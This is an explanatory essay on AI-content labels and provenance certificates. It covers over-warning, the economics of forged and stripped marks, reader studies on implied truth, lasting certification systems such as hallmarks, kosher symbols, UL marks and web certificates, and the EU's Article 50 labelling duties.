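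Suppose a shop has a 1% chance of a lawsuit that would cost it $30,000. The expected loss is $300, and laboratory tests to prove its goods safe might cost thousands. A $20 sign removes most of the risk, so the shop puts one up without finding out whether anyone is in danger. Many owners made the same calculation, and the warnings spread to car parks, hotels and furniture. In 2018, a Los Angeles judge ruled that coffee sellers had to warn customers about acrylamide, a chemical that forms when coffee beans are roasted. California exempted coffee the next year.

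California has since tried to make the warnings more specific. Rules that took effect in 2018 required the full-length version to name at least one chemical, but businesses could use a short version that named none. Newer rules require the short version to name one too, with a transition period until 2028. Businesses still have an incentive to over-warn, because an unnecessary warning carries almost no risk for them.

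Meta made a similar mistake with AI labels in spring 2024, when it began to put "Made with AI" on Facebook, Instagram and Threads posts if it found standard AI signals in a file's metadata. Photo-editing software adds those signals for small AI repairs as well as for wholly generated pictures, and Meta's label did not distinguish between them. Photographers soon complained that the label was appearing on real photographs. They included Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, whose picture of a basketball game was labeled. PetaPixel found that using Photoshop's AI tool to remove a small speck was enough to trigger the label.

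On 1 July, Meta changed the wording to "AI info", which readers could click for an explanation. The new wording no longer implied that photographers had generated their pictures, but it still covered everything from a removed speck to a fully synthetic scene. In September, Meta moved the label into the post's menu for content that people had only edited with AI, but kept it visible on content it identified as wholly generated.

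That was fairer to photographers, but whether a picture was edited or generated with AI does not determine how misleading it is. If someone uses AI to put a politician's face into a real photograph of a riot, the picture counts as edited and the notice goes in the menu, while a harmless cartoon generated from scratch gets the visible label. Meta could do better by showing readers which part of the picture changed, as Young and colleagues recommend.

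## How a label stops telling readers anything

Lenient certifiers and faulty cameras produce false labels. As these become more common, buyers pay less for the label, and honest makers may stop finding it worthwhile. AI marks lose value differently, because readers have to judge the content that carries no mark.

### How forgers use up the premium

In the earlier print example, a fully trusted certificate that a human made the print raises its price from $20 to $30 and costs an honest artist $2. If anybody can get a false certificate for $6, the first forger gains $4 a print, so others follow. Buyers can't tell which certificates are false, but they know roughly how common forgeries are, so they pay less for every certified print.

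If a share *q* of certified prints is genuine, the certificate adds 10*q* dollars to the price. A false certificate costs $6, so forgers keep entering until *q* falls to 60% and the certificate adds only $6. Artists still earn more with a certificate than without one, but they earn $24 a print instead of $28.

At that point there are about 67 forged certificates for every 100 genuine ones. The 100 artists have lost a total of $400. The forgers have spent the same amount on certificates and are no better off than if they had sold their prints openly as AI work. Buyers pay a fair price on average, and only the sellers of the false certificates gain.

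If a false certificate costs only $1, forgers would keep entering until 10% of certified prints were genuine and the premium was $1. Artists won't pay $2 for a certificate that adds only $1 to the price, so they stop certifying. Every certified print is then a forgery, so buyers pay nothing extra for the certificate and forgers stop using it too.

| Cost of a false certificate | Genuine share of certified prints | Premium | What an honest artist earns |
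|---|---|---|---|
| More than $10 | 100% | $10 | $28 |
| $6 | 60% | $6 | $24 |
| $3 | 30% | $3 | $21 |
| $1 | Nobody certifies | None | At least $20 |

The label stops working when a false certificate costs less than an honest one. If the false one costs more, the label can still work despite a lot of fraud. For example, when a forgery costs $3, 70% of certified prints are fakes, but artists still gain $1 by certifying.

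### What changes if the assumptions fail

This calculation assumes an unlimited supply of AI prints. Suppose there are only 50 for every 100 human-made ones, and a false certificate costs $1. All 50 AI sellers buy one, so two thirds of certified prints are human-made and each sells for $26.67, the same price buyers would pay for a random print if certificates didn't exist. But an artist who dropped the certificate would look like an AI seller and get $20, so everyone keeps paying for it. This is a pooling equilibrium, in which buyers learn nothing from the certificate because every print has one.

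The calculation also assumes that buyers know how common forgeries are. If they believe that 90% of certified prints are genuine, whatever the true share, the premium stays at $9. A forgery that costs $6 to make then earns a $3 profit however many others there are, so nothing stops more forgers from entering. Buyers keep paying the premium even after the label has stopped being evidence that a print is genuine, and they bear the loss. This version probably describes online content better than the first, because readers rarely find out that a label was false.

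Forgery is also harder for sellers who dislike lying or lack the skill, so those who find it easiest enter first and make a profit. If there are few of them, the premium stays higher than in the table. An expected penalty has the same effect as a higher certificate price. With the $1 certificate, an expected penalty slightly above $1 keeps the label in use, and one above $9 drives out all forgers.

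A collapse may be hard to reverse. A certifier could make the label fully reliable again by raising the cost of a false certificate to $15. But if buyers still think the label is worthless, no artist will pay $2 for it, and buyers will never see the honest certificates that might change their minds. The certifier might have to give certificates away for a while or start again under a new name.

### Human work without a working label

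Without a certificate, artists sell in the same pool as AI prints, as in Akerlof's used-car market. Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, argues that this is already driving out work that takes people years to learn. The argument begins with the buyer's decision to check how a work was made. Checking is worthwhile only if

**reliability of the check × difference in value ≥ cost of the check.**

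A check's reliability runs from 0, if it reveals nothing, to 1, if it always identifies the source. If an expert's opinion has a reliability of 0.5 and a human-made print is worth $10 more than an AI print, the opinion is worth at most $5. No expert would work for that, so nobody checks, and every print sells for the average value of all the prints, human-made and AI.

A modest increase in AI work can drive all the artists out of a market instead of only some. Suppose 100 artists have costs spread evenly between $22 and $28 per print. If 40 AI prints join the market, the average value of a print falls to about $27, and the artists with the highest costs leave. Their departure lowers the average again, and a few more leave. The process stops when about 76 artists remain and prints sell for $26.54. If 60 AI prints join instead, the process continues until every artist has left.

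Cao sorts fields by how well checking has held up. Doctors still review AI-written hospital summaries because mistakes could harm patients. Lawyers check AI-written briefs because courts have punished those who filed invented citations. Academic reviewers have had more trouble. At least 50 of 300 submissions examined from a 2026 machine-learning conference contained fabricated citations, and three to five expert reviewers had read each of those papers without noticing. Reviewers could have looked up every reference, but they don't have time to do that for thousands of papers.

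This is good evidence that checking fails when the volume is high and mistakes have few consequences for the checker, but much weaker evidence that skilled people are leaving as a result. Cao cites a 16% relative fall in employment among early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI. But an employer who replaces a junior writer with a chatbot knows which of them wrote the text, so those jobs can disappear even when everybody can tell human work from AI work.

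A second objection is that human work might survive as a luxury, as handwoven cloth did after the power loom. Cao replies that cloth is a final product, while research and writing feed into later research and the training of AI models. This seems right for scientific papers but less convincing for decorative prints. Cao also accepts that where AI work is as good and people only consume it, replacing the human maker may be efficient. Reputation, subsidies and enjoyment of the work can also keep people working when the price doesn't cover their costs.

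A reliable authenticity claim would let artists distinguish their work from AI content. Cao recommends making the production process visible, with audits or liability to back up what producers disclose. But on a platform like YouTube, which says that disclosing AI use doesn't limit a video's audience or its eligibility to earn money, human makers gain from accurate labels only if viewers choose their work because of the labels.

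### The chance that an unlabelled item is AI-made

An AI mark raises the question of how far to trust content that doesn't carry one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the answer. Let *a* be the AI-made share of all content and *k* the coverage, the share of AI content that still shows its mark. If no human-made content carries a false mark, then

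**chance that an unlabelled item is AI-made = a(1 − k) / (1 − ak).**

The chance that an unlabelled item is AI-made is the number of unlabelled AI items divided by the number of all unlabelled items. Suppose 400 of 1,000 items are AI-made and 67% of those carry a label. That leaves 132 unlabelled AI items alongside 600 unlabelled human-made ones, so an unlabelled item has an 18% chance of being AI-made.

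The last two columns of the table apply these chances to prints, with AI prints that carry their mark selling for $20.

| Coverage | Unlabelled AI items per 1,000 | Chance that an unlabelled item is AI-made | Price of an unlabelled print | Gain from stripping the mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 400 | 40% | $26.00 | $6.00 |
| 30% | 280 | 32% | $26.82 | $6.82 |
| 67% | 132 | 18% | $28.20 | $8.20 |
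| 95% | 20 | 3% | $29.68 | $9.68 |

Indicator's first audit of platforms found an overall labeling rate of about 30%, and the best platforms in its second audit reached 67%. At 30% coverage, a missing label hardly changes what a reader should believe about whether content is AI-generated.

The result also depends on what share of content is AI-made. If 80% were, an unlabelled item would have a 17% chance of being AI-made even if 95% of AI content were labelled. As AI content becomes more common, platforms therefore have to label a larger share of it to keep a missing label equally informative.

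An average can mislead readers about a particular picture, because the people who strip marks are mostly those with something to gain. Marks might appear on 95% of AI-made holiday cartoons but only 10% of fake news photographs. If 40% of dramatic flood pictures from anonymous accounts were AI-made and only a tenth of those kept their marks, an unlabelled one would have a 38% chance of being AI-made, far above the overall figure of 3%.

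### Why better coverage rewards stripping

As coverage improves, unlabelled content becomes more trustworthy, so people gain more by removing a mark. In the table, the gain rises from $6.82 at 30% coverage to $9.68 at 95%. If stripping costs $8 a print, including the risk of a penalty, it is unprofitable at 30% coverage but profitable at 67%.

This limits how far coverage can rise. If sellers are free to strip labels and respond only to money, coverage settles where the gain from stripping a label equals the cost. At a cost of $8, that is 62.5%. If a platform raised coverage further by improving its labelling software, more sellers would strip labels and coverage would fall again. Full coverage would require a stripping cost of at least $10, the whole premium. If stripping cost less than $6, every seller would do it.

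Better coverage is still worth having. Raising it from 30% to 95% cuts the number of unlabelled AI items from 280 to 20 per 1,000. Although buyers overpay more for each one, the total overpayment falls from about $1,900 to less than $200. The paradox matters most when a single deception could do great harm. Someone with one forged video of a politician would much rather release it where 97% of unlabelled videos are real than where 68% are.

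### How readers treat a missing label

These calculations assume that readers draw the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a game in which a sender could disclose information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback, which online readers usually lack. The senders who withheld information had predicted receivers' reactions accurately on average, so they seem to have known they could get away with it.

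Labeling some items can make readers trust the unlabeled ones even more. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 5,271 Americans a mix of true and false headlines. For some participants, half of the false headlines carried a notice that fact-checkers disputed them. The notice lowered a headline's accuracy rating by about three points on a 100-point scale. It also raised the ratings of headlines without a notice by about one point, whether true or false. Among participants asked about the headlines without a notice, about a fifth thought fact-checkers had verified them.

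A second experiment put a red "FALSE" stamp on three quarters of the false headlines and asked 1,568 people what they would share. When no headlines were stamped, participants said they would share 29.8% of the false ones. With stamps, they said they would share 16.1% of the stamped headlines but 36.2% of the unstamped false ones. Overall, the stamps still cut the sharing of false headlines to about 21%. The researchers had told participants that an unstamped headline might be unchecked, and *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* also notes that the effect on unstamped headlines persists despite such explanations.

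It can be reasonable to trust headlines more when they have no warning. Pennycook and colleagues proved that a reader who follows Bayes' rule will always trust a headline somewhat more if it could have had a warning and doesn't. This extra trust is justified on average, but it is misplaced for false headlines that didn't get a warning.

AI labels have a similar effect, though a smaller one than the formula suggests. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, half of them with AI-generated or AI-altered images, and asked whether the events pictured had happened. Labelling half of the AI images lowered ratings of the labelled images by about nine points out of 100 and raised ratings of unlabelled images by about two. By Bayes' rule, someone who knew those proportions but couldn't judge the pictures by eye should have raised their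 estimate of the chance that an unlabelled image was genuine from 50% to 67%. The participants didn't know the proportions and could look for flaws, so a smaller change was reasonable.

The nine points matter far more than the two to someone deciding whether to strip a label. On this evidence, the coverage paradox is real but weak, at least in a ten-minute survey, though it might grow as people get used to seeing labels. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which reports two experiments with 11,044 people, also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

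Readers also use AI labels to judge whether the accompanying claim is true, which the labels don't address. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people in the United States and the EU to judge 24 posts that paired true and false claims with real and AI-generated pictures. The labels made people reject more true claims that came with AI pictures. As mentioned earlier, they also made people believe fewer false claims with AI pictures but more with real photographs. People would likewise be more inclined to believe a caption that puts today's date on an old photograph of a flood.

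Overall, the labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, though the effect was barely statistically significant. The true claims with AI pictures were partly artificial, since the researchers wrote them to fit pictures that had originally accompanied false claims. The effect may also depend on the medium. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that Altay and Gilardi found no such spillover for text headlines.

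One group of people saw posts in which a third of the labels were wrong, and they still treated labelled AI pictures as a sign that the post's claim was false. Buyers in the print market notice when labels become unreliable and discount them, but a platform can't count on its readers to do the same.

### Labelling genuine content too

Pennycook and colleagues found that also stamping "TRUE" on three quarters of the true headlines stopped people from taking a missing stamp as reassurance. People became slightly less willing to share unstamped headlines than if there had been no stamps. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that a "human-made" label might have the same effect for images, and YouTube's "captured with a camera" notice is an early example of such a label.

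A missing record means more when most honest makers attach one, as Susser and colleagues point out. In the example with 67% coverage, if half of all genuine content carries a reliable authenticity claim, the chance that an unlabelled item is AI-made rises from 18% to 31%. If 90% of genuine content carries one, the chance rises to 69%. A forger then gains much less by stripping an AI mark, because the unlabelled item looks suspicious anyway.

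Readers would be just as suspicious of honest people who have no label. In the 69% case, 60 of every 1,000 items are genuine but unlabelled, and given the odds, readers would be right to doubt every one of them.

### Real evidence dismissed as fake

Once forgeries are common, someone caught on a genuine recording can say that AI made it. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron called the benefit of such denials the "liar's dividend". *Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a report by Princeton researchers on a workshop with journalists and technologists, points out that dismissing something true now takes almost no effort, while verifying it takes time and is getting harder.

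Spence's argument implies that a denial should persuade nobody if guilty people can make it as easily as innocent people. Such a denial can still work by reminding listeners of a doubt they already had. *The Liar's Dividend*, by the political scientists Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, tested this in five survey experiments that showed more than 15,000 Americans real political scandals and fictional responses to them. Politicians who falsely called the story misinformation kept more support than those who apologised or stayed silent. The tactic worked against written reports but largely failed against video. The experiments took place before realistic AI video was widely available, so the tactic may work better against video now.

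Readers already have doubts that a liar can exploit. In the study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, 67% of the participants who saw only correct labels said they had noticed unlabeled AI images, although there were none. Participants in general were also more inclined to call a true claim false than a false claim true.

A signature made at the moment of capture is the best defence against false claims that a real photograph is fake, but as more photographs carry signatures, such claims become more plausible for photographs without one. Pointing to the missing signature would be enough, so a liar wouldn't need a reversal attack that uses a planted watermark or a staged imitation. *Beyond AI-Generated Labels* argues that public trust should rest on context and accountable sources rather than the presence of a mark. This is sensible advice for newsrooms, but readers scrolling past a picture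 have little time to follow it.

### Who loses when a missing record looks suspicious

Some groups are more likely than others to lack provenance records. A resident who films a flood on an older phone has none to attach, and neither do many of the freelancers and social media users whose pictures newsrooms depend on. Schellmann and colleagues ask how audiences will react when such pictures appear next to ones with full credentials in the same publication.

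Even a newsroom that wants to keep its provenance manifests can lose them. Schellmann and colleagues describe a news organisation that was among the first to adopt C2PA. Its photo import software stripped the manifests until the organisation persuaded the supplier to fix it. When the organisation later changed its archiving system, it had to test for the same problem again. Its publishing software still doesn't support the standard, so the manifests are lost at publication. The organisation has intact manifests in-house, but to the public its photographs look the same as ones that never had any.

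A newspaper could show readers an icon, but they would have to take the paper's word for what it meant. Schellmann and colleagues think an icon might even weaken the brand of a well-known national newspaper, which readers already trust, while a local paper reporting on distant events could gain more from one. But local papers are also the least able to pay for certificates and spend months pressing software suppliers for changes.

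News organisations that send photographers into hostile places sometimes give them cameras that don't record C2PA metadata, because a government could use it to track them. If readers learn to distrust pictures without credentials, that government will find it easier to dismiss the photographs it least wants anyone to believe.

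## Certification marks that lasted, and why

Some marks have stayed credible for decades, even though sellers could profit by faking them. Four examples are hallmarks on British gold and silver, kosher symbols on American food, UL safety marks on electrical goods, and the certificates that identify websites. Each certifies something buyers cannot see for themselves. Sellers want all four marks, but they often want to remove marks that identify content as AI-generated. These examples are therefore a better guide to the future of authenticity claims than to the future of AI marks.

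### Hallmarks on gold and silver

A buyer cannot tell by eye how much of a silver ring is silver, but an assay office can find out by X-raying the ring or analysing a small scraping. London's office has protected buyers for more than 700 years, according to its director, quoted in the British Hallmarking Council's *Touchstone 2025 award winners announced* (2025).

Under the *Hallmarking Act 1973*, each article first gets a registered mark identifying the maker or sponsor. The assay office then tests the article and adds its own marks only if every part meets the minimum standard. Traders who describe an unmarked article as gold, silver, platinum or palladium commit an offence, with exceptions for very light items and a few others.

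The Act also covers attacks much like those on provenance labels. Removing or defacing a mark without an assay office's written consent is an offence. Anyone who counterfeits a mark to deceive, or moves a genuine mark from one article to another, faces up to ten years in prison. Anyone who doubts a mark can have the article tested again, so a forger risks exposure for as long as the article exists.

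Unmarked goods now seem to be a bigger problem than forged marks. The four UK Assay Offices (2025) complained in an open letter that online marketplaces sell large quantities of unhallmarked jewellery to British buyers. Enforcement requires proof that a trader possessed the goods for sale, which is often impossible to get when a marketplace presents itself as an intermediary. The offices want marketplaces to share legal responsibility with sellers.

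The number of articles hallmarked each year fell from 34.8 million in 2001 to 8 million in 2024, according to the British Hallmarking Council's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024* (2025). The Council attributes the fall only partly to online fraud, and also blames austerity, Brexit, changing tastes and the price of gold. Local trading standards services, which enforce the Hallmarking Act, have also lost more than half their budgets in a decade.

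Officers still find offenders when someone pays for enforcement. In a London operation funded by the city's assay office, they visited 311 retailers, issued more than 200 warnings and seized over £250,000 worth of unmarked jewellery. These figures don't show how common offences are, because officers presumably chose some shops they already suspected.

The system has weak points. The four assay offices fund the Council that supervises them, so its budget shrinks when they do less business. The offices can also open branches on manufacturers' premises, which has led to complaints about an uneven market. In 2024, the Council discovered an unapproved assay office. The office stopped hallmarking, and the authorities issued only an informal warning.

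### Kosher food

In 1925, New York City's Department of Markets estimated that 40% of the meat sold there as kosher was not kosher. Trade associations and consumer advocates put the share at 50% to 65%. *Competitive Third-Party Regulation* (Lytton, 2014) describes how private agencies later made kosher labels on packaged food far more reliable.

Factory production made kosher rules cheaper to follow. A kosher butcher needs a specially trained slaughterer and constant supervision, so one who substitutes ordinary meat saves a lot on each sale. A factory needs an initial inspection and then visits that range from weekly to yearly. The American Interest's *Is That Kosher* (2013) puts certification fees at $2,000 to $100,000 a year. A $20,000 fee spread over a million boxes of cake mix comes to two cents a box, so a manufacturer would save very little by cheating.

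The largest agency, the Orthodox Union (OU), also changed how inspectors were paid. Companies had often paid a local rabbi directly for approving their products. The OU had them pay its central office instead, and gave its staff fixed salaries that did not depend on whether a product passed.

More than 300 kosher agencies now compete for clients. In Bolton and colleagues' model of credit ratings, such competition encourages leniency. Lytton argues that kosher agencies have resisted leniency partly because they rely on one another's work. An agency that certifies ice cream has to trust the agency that certified the vanilla extract, since one non-kosher ingredient would make the whole product non-kosher.

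Religious Jews make up only about 8% of people who choose food because it is kosher, but they also help police the labels by calling agency hotlines about suspicious ones and warning one another. If they stopped trusting an agency, its certification would lose most of its value.

The OU certifies half a million products a year, investigates about 500 questionable uses of its symbol and takes action in 50 cases, or one for every 10,000 products. That rate is impressive, but the OU supplied the figures, and they exclude mistakes that nobody noticed. Lytton finds such figures credible because kosher agencies regularly publish embarrassing alerts about their own errors.

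Meat is still harder to police. In March 2013, a private investigator's video appeared to show workers at Doheny, a kosher butcher in Los Angeles, bringing in boxes of meat at night without an inspector, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Faith in a kosher butcher is shaken in wake of video* (2013). LAist reported that competitors were already suspicious of Doheny's very low prices. According to Lytton's *Scandal and Self-Correction in Kosher Food*, the inspector had unlocked the door for deliveries and left.

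The Rabbinical Council of California withdrew its certification, but it had heard about suspicious practices at Doheny years earlier, according to the Jewish Journal's *Doheny Kosher scandal* (2013). It had also tightened its rules after a similar scandal at another large butcher in 1990. This time, several restaurants moved to a rival agency, and the council asked the OU to audit its work. Rivals and customers did eventually punish a careless certifier, but only after a private investigator had done the inspector's job.

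### UL safety marks

UL, originally Underwriters Laboratories, began testing building materials and electrical goods in the 1890s with money from fire insurers. Insurers had an unusually strong reason to want accurate results because they paid for fire damage. They later made cover conditional on UL-approved building materials. In UL's early decades, according to Lytton, it charged the same fee whether a product passed or failed, and in larger regions it rotated inspectors between routes so they wouldn't grow careless.

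A laboratory test covers only the sample the manufacturer sends in, so UL continues to inspect the factory after approval. UL says its inspectors arrive unannounced and check a randomly chosen item from the production line against the certification requirements. They typically visit four times a year, according to UL Japan's *Factory inspection and labeling services*.

UL (2020) bases the number of inspections on how many UL marks a factory uses, for life-safety products and others whose manufacture is more variable. Manufacturers typically buy these marks as labels from UL or an authorised supplier. A factory that uses far more marks than expected will therefore be inspected more often. The organic grain trade had no such count when Randy Constant sold conventional grain under genuine certificates.

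The evidence that UL's certification is reliable is mostly expert judgement. Lytton cites Ross Cheit, who studied private safety standards from the 1970s and 1980s and considered UL's certification highly reliable. Cheit found that unreasonable standards were more often too strict than too lax, though critics have accused UL of both.

Factory visits cannot catch a manufacturer that prints the mark without applying for it. UL's Paul Brown told the American Bar Association that counterfeiters use UL's marks to give their products "a halo of credibility". In 2016, UL tested 400 counterfeit phone chargers with false UL marks, and 397 failed basic safety tests. UL has a strong reason to pursue counterfeiters because its reputation is one of its main assets. Manufacturers who paid for certification also want UL to stop rivals who did not.

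### How browsers police website certificates

C2PA took its certificates and trust lists from the technology that protects websites. A website's basic certificate certifies only that whoever holds a particular key controls a particular web address. A certificate authority can test this automatically, for example by asking the applicant to put a random code on the site. If a site's certificate does not trace back to an authority on the browser's trust list, the browser shows a full-page warning.

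Websites choose their own certificate authority and often pay it, much as bond issuers choose and pay a rating agency. A careless authority endangers even sites that never dealt with it, because any trusted authority can normally issue a certificate for any address. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla provide the main restraint, because they maintain the lists of trusted authorities and can remove one from them. They do not depend on an authority's fees, and their users suffer if it fails.

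In the summer of 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued at least 531 false certificates. One covered Google's main web addresses. Anyone able to redirect a person's internet traffic could use it to pose as Gmail, and most browsers would show the usual padlock. The security company Fox-IT later found that about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, had probably been exposed to the false Google certificate.

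In July, DigiNotar discovered the break-in and revoked the false certificates it had found, but it did not warn the public. The fraud became public in late August, when a Gmail user in Iran asked about a warning in Google's Chrome browser. Chrome showed the warning because DigiNotar was not on its built-in list of the authorities that Google used.

Browser makers began removing DigiNotar from their trust lists within days, and the company was bankrupt by the end of September. Removal is a much harsher penalty than a fine, because an authority that browsers reject has almost nothing to sell. But the fraud was discovered partly because Google happened to own both the imitated website and a browser that could recognise the false certificate, a protection that a small bank would not have had.

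### Public logs and the removal of Symantec

Google engineers responded by designing public logs of certificates, where website owners can look for certificates issued in their name. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends its details to several logs. Each log returns a signed promise to publish them, usually within a day. Chrome has required these promises for all new certificates since 2018, so an authority can't easily issue a usable certificate in secret.

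Log operators also have to prove that nobody has quietly deleted an entry. Software hashes each certificate, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating the pairing step until one hash represents the whole log. Each step halves the number of hashes, so proving that a certificate is in a log of a billion takes about 30 hashes, or less than a kilobyte. A similar proof shows that today's log contains everything in yesterday's.

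In September 2015, Google found in the logs that Symantec, one of the largest authorities, had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Symantec said it was a test and dismissed the employees responsible. It then found 164 more unauthorised certificates for existing sites, and 2,458 for addresses that nobody had registered.

More faults emerged in 2017, and Google accused Symantec of failing to properly supervise the issuing of at least 30,000 certificates. Symantec called this exaggerated and admitted to only 127 faulty ones. Google had some stake in the dispute, since it had recently announced its own certificate authority.

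Browser makers could not remove Symantec in a few days, as they had DigiNotar. Symantec had issued more than 30% of the certificates valid in early 2015, so sudden removal would have caused warnings across much of the web. Chrome instead withdrew trust in stages, finishing in October 2018, about 19 months after Google first proposed doing so. In the meantime, Symantec sold its certificate business to its rival DigiCert. Even a very large certifier could therefore lose browsers' trust, though its size delayed the removal.

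Public logs only help if somebody reads them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address service run by the network company Cloudflare. Windows trusted Fina, though Chrome, Firefox and Safari did not. The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare, which sells log monitoring, did not notice them until other people reported them in September 2025. Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse.

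Browsers have never been very good at checking whether an authority has revoked a certificate, and C2PA tools share this weakness. The industry has responded by making certificates expire sooner. The maximum life of a new website certificate fell from 398 to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 47 days in 2029. Authorities can recheck so often because software does the checks. A photograph's provenance record would become useless as evidence if it expired in the same way.

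### Why browsers dropped the company name and the padlock

From 2007, websites could buy an extended-validation certificate. The certificate authority also checked that a legally registered company owned the site, and browsers displayed the company's name in the address bar, often in green. In 2017, the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company in Kentucky called Stripe, Inc, the same name as a well-known payments business based in California. He then obtained an extended-validation certificate for it. The whole process cost $177 and took less than an hour of his time.

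Carroll's company was real, and the certificate gave its name correctly. But company names are unique only within one jurisdiction, and few people would check whether the Stripe named on their screen was registered in Kentucky. Google also tested removing the company name from Chrome's address bar and found that people behaved much the same without it. Chrome and Firefox moved the name into a menu in 2019, and Safari had already stopped showing it.

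The padlock lost its value for a different reason. It showed that the connection was encrypted and that the site controlled its address, but many people thought it showed that the site was honest. Certificates then became free and automatic, especially after the non-profit authority Let's Encrypt opened to the public in 2015. This was good for privacy, but it also let fraudsters get padlocks for fake bank sites. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, reported that the share of phishing sites that used encryption rose from about a quarter in 2017 to 84% at the end of 2020.

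Suppose one site in 100 is fraudulent, and 95% of honest sites and 84% of fraudulent ones have a padlock. A padlock then lowers the chance that a site is fraudulent only from 1% to 0.9%. Google reported that just 11% of participants in a 2021 study understood exactly what the padlock meant. In 2023, Chrome replaced it with an icon of two sliders, meant to suggest settings instead of safety.

The certificates still do their original job of preventing most attempts to read or alter traffic in transit, and browsers still reject invalid ones. Chrome also warns people when a site has no encryption, which makes sense because nearly every honest site now has it. The padlock failed as a sign that a site's owner could be trusted, but the certificate behind it had never promised that.

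Readers could take the "cr" pin for Content Credentials as a sign of approval, much as people wrongly trusted the padlock, but the pin can appear on either an AI image or a camera photograph.

### What the lasting marks have in common

In all four systems, the people who want the mark usually pay the certifier, as they did with TRUSTe's privacy seals and credit ratings. A mark can therefore last even when applicants pay for it. The lasting systems limit the conflict of interest by separating the inspector's pay from the result, or by making a lenient decision cost the certifier more than it earns. A browser's threat to remove a certificate authority is particularly effective at making leniency unprofitable.

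The certification marks that lasted also make claims narrow enough to test. A hallmark certifies the purity of the metal, but not that the ring is well made or that the seller owns it. A kosher symbol does not certify that food is healthy. The claim behind TRUSTe's privacy seal was much vaguer.

Four surviving systems are not enough to prove which conditions matter most, and none meets every condition fully. But their failures mostly occurred where a condition was weak, as when Doheny's inspector left or nobody at Cloudflare noticed the false certificates. The table applies the same conditions to provenance labels.

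| Condition | C2PA authenticity claims | AI marks | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection independent of the seller | Weak: manufacturers submit evidence about their own products | Weak: AI companies mark their own output | An assayer tests the ring itself, but no inspector watches a photograph being taken |
| A cheap recheck | Good for the signature, impossible for the event | Partial: a detector can find a mark but can't show that an unmarked file never had one | A ring can be assayed again, but a past scene cannot be revisited |
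| A gatekeeper able to expel certifiers | Partial: C2PA controls a trust list, but tools enforce revocations unevenly | Mostly missing: anyone can run a generator that adds no mark | A browser can block a website, but an unlabelled picture still appears |
| A buyer or rival who gains by exposing fraud | Partial: news agencies, rival manufacturers and researchers | Weak: mainly human makers who lose sales to hidden AI work | Google could recognise a false certificate for its own site, but a stranger can't recognise a false record of a street |
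| A narrow claim | Good: this product signed this file | Good when it names the system and what it did | Readers treat both labels as judgements about truth |

C2PA could strengthen some of these conditions by copying the web more closely. Young and colleagues want the maintainers of trust lists to update the lists regularly as they deal with security incidents. A public log of identity certificates would also let a newspaper watch for certificates that someone else had obtained in its name.

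Such a log would help much less with ordinary photographs. Each Pixel picture has its own key, so no outsider would know which entries to question. A log would not have exposed the Nikon forgeries either, because they were signed with a genuine certificate. UL's testing of random samples from the production line is a better model for that problem.

Picture agencies and insurers could also act as gatekeepers in their own markets. An agency that accepted only photographs with a valid camera record could automatically reject files without one, as a browser rejects a bad certificate, and could stop accepting a camera model found to have a fault. It would lose some genuine pictures from people without suitable cameras. A social media site with the same rule would shut out most of its users, so it has much less power to make camera manufacturers improve.

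## What legal duties and penalties change

Browser makers can ruin a careless certificate authority by rejecting its certificates. No private gatekeeper has that power over AI labels, so governments have begun to impose penalties. The EU, California, China and India now require AI labels by law. Their rules apply to different parties, and most leave someone free to remove a label that someone else had to attach.

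| | AI provider | Platform | Person who posts | Maker of removal tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Must mark output and make it detectable | No duty to display the mark under the marking rules | Must disclose deepfakes and some text, but only in professional use | No general ban |
| California | Must mark images, video and audio | From 2027, must show provenance data and not knowingly strip it | No duty | No general ban |
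| China | Must add visible and hidden marks | Must look for marks and label posts | Must declare AI content and not maliciously remove marks | Banned |
| India | Must label realistic images, video and audio | Large platforms must ask about AI use, check the answer and label posts | Must declare AI content to large platforms | Online services may not let users remove labels |

### Providers and professional users in the EU

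Article 50 of the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. It distinguishes providers, who put an AI system on the market under their own name, from deployers, who use one in their work. Under the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, providers must mark AI-generated sound, images, video and text in a form that software can read. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". A provider therefore has a defence if an attacker strips a mark that no available method could have protected. Systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply, under the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*.

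Deployers must disclose deepfakes, meaning AI-made or AI-altered images, sound or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. They must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest. People must be able to notice the disclosure without special tools, according to the European Commission's guidance page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, so a hidden watermark isn't enough.

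Providers don't have to mark source code or the results of standard editing. The editing exemption should avoid a repeat of Meta's mistake, when removing a speck could trigger a "Made with AI" label, but it also gives providers a reason to describe a powerful tool as an editing aid.

The exemption for published text affects readers more. A publisher can leave AI-written news unlabelled if someone with relevant knowledge has reviewed its substance, not just its spelling, and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it. The exemption is sensible because somebody is accountable for the article, but it lets European news sites lawfully publish unlabelled articles written mostly by a chatbot.

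Article 50 also does little for the artists in the print market. A decorative AI print isn't presented as showing a real person or event, so its seller probably has no duty under the deepfake rule to say how it was made. A buyer deceived by a false "human-made" claim would have to rely on ordinary consumer law.

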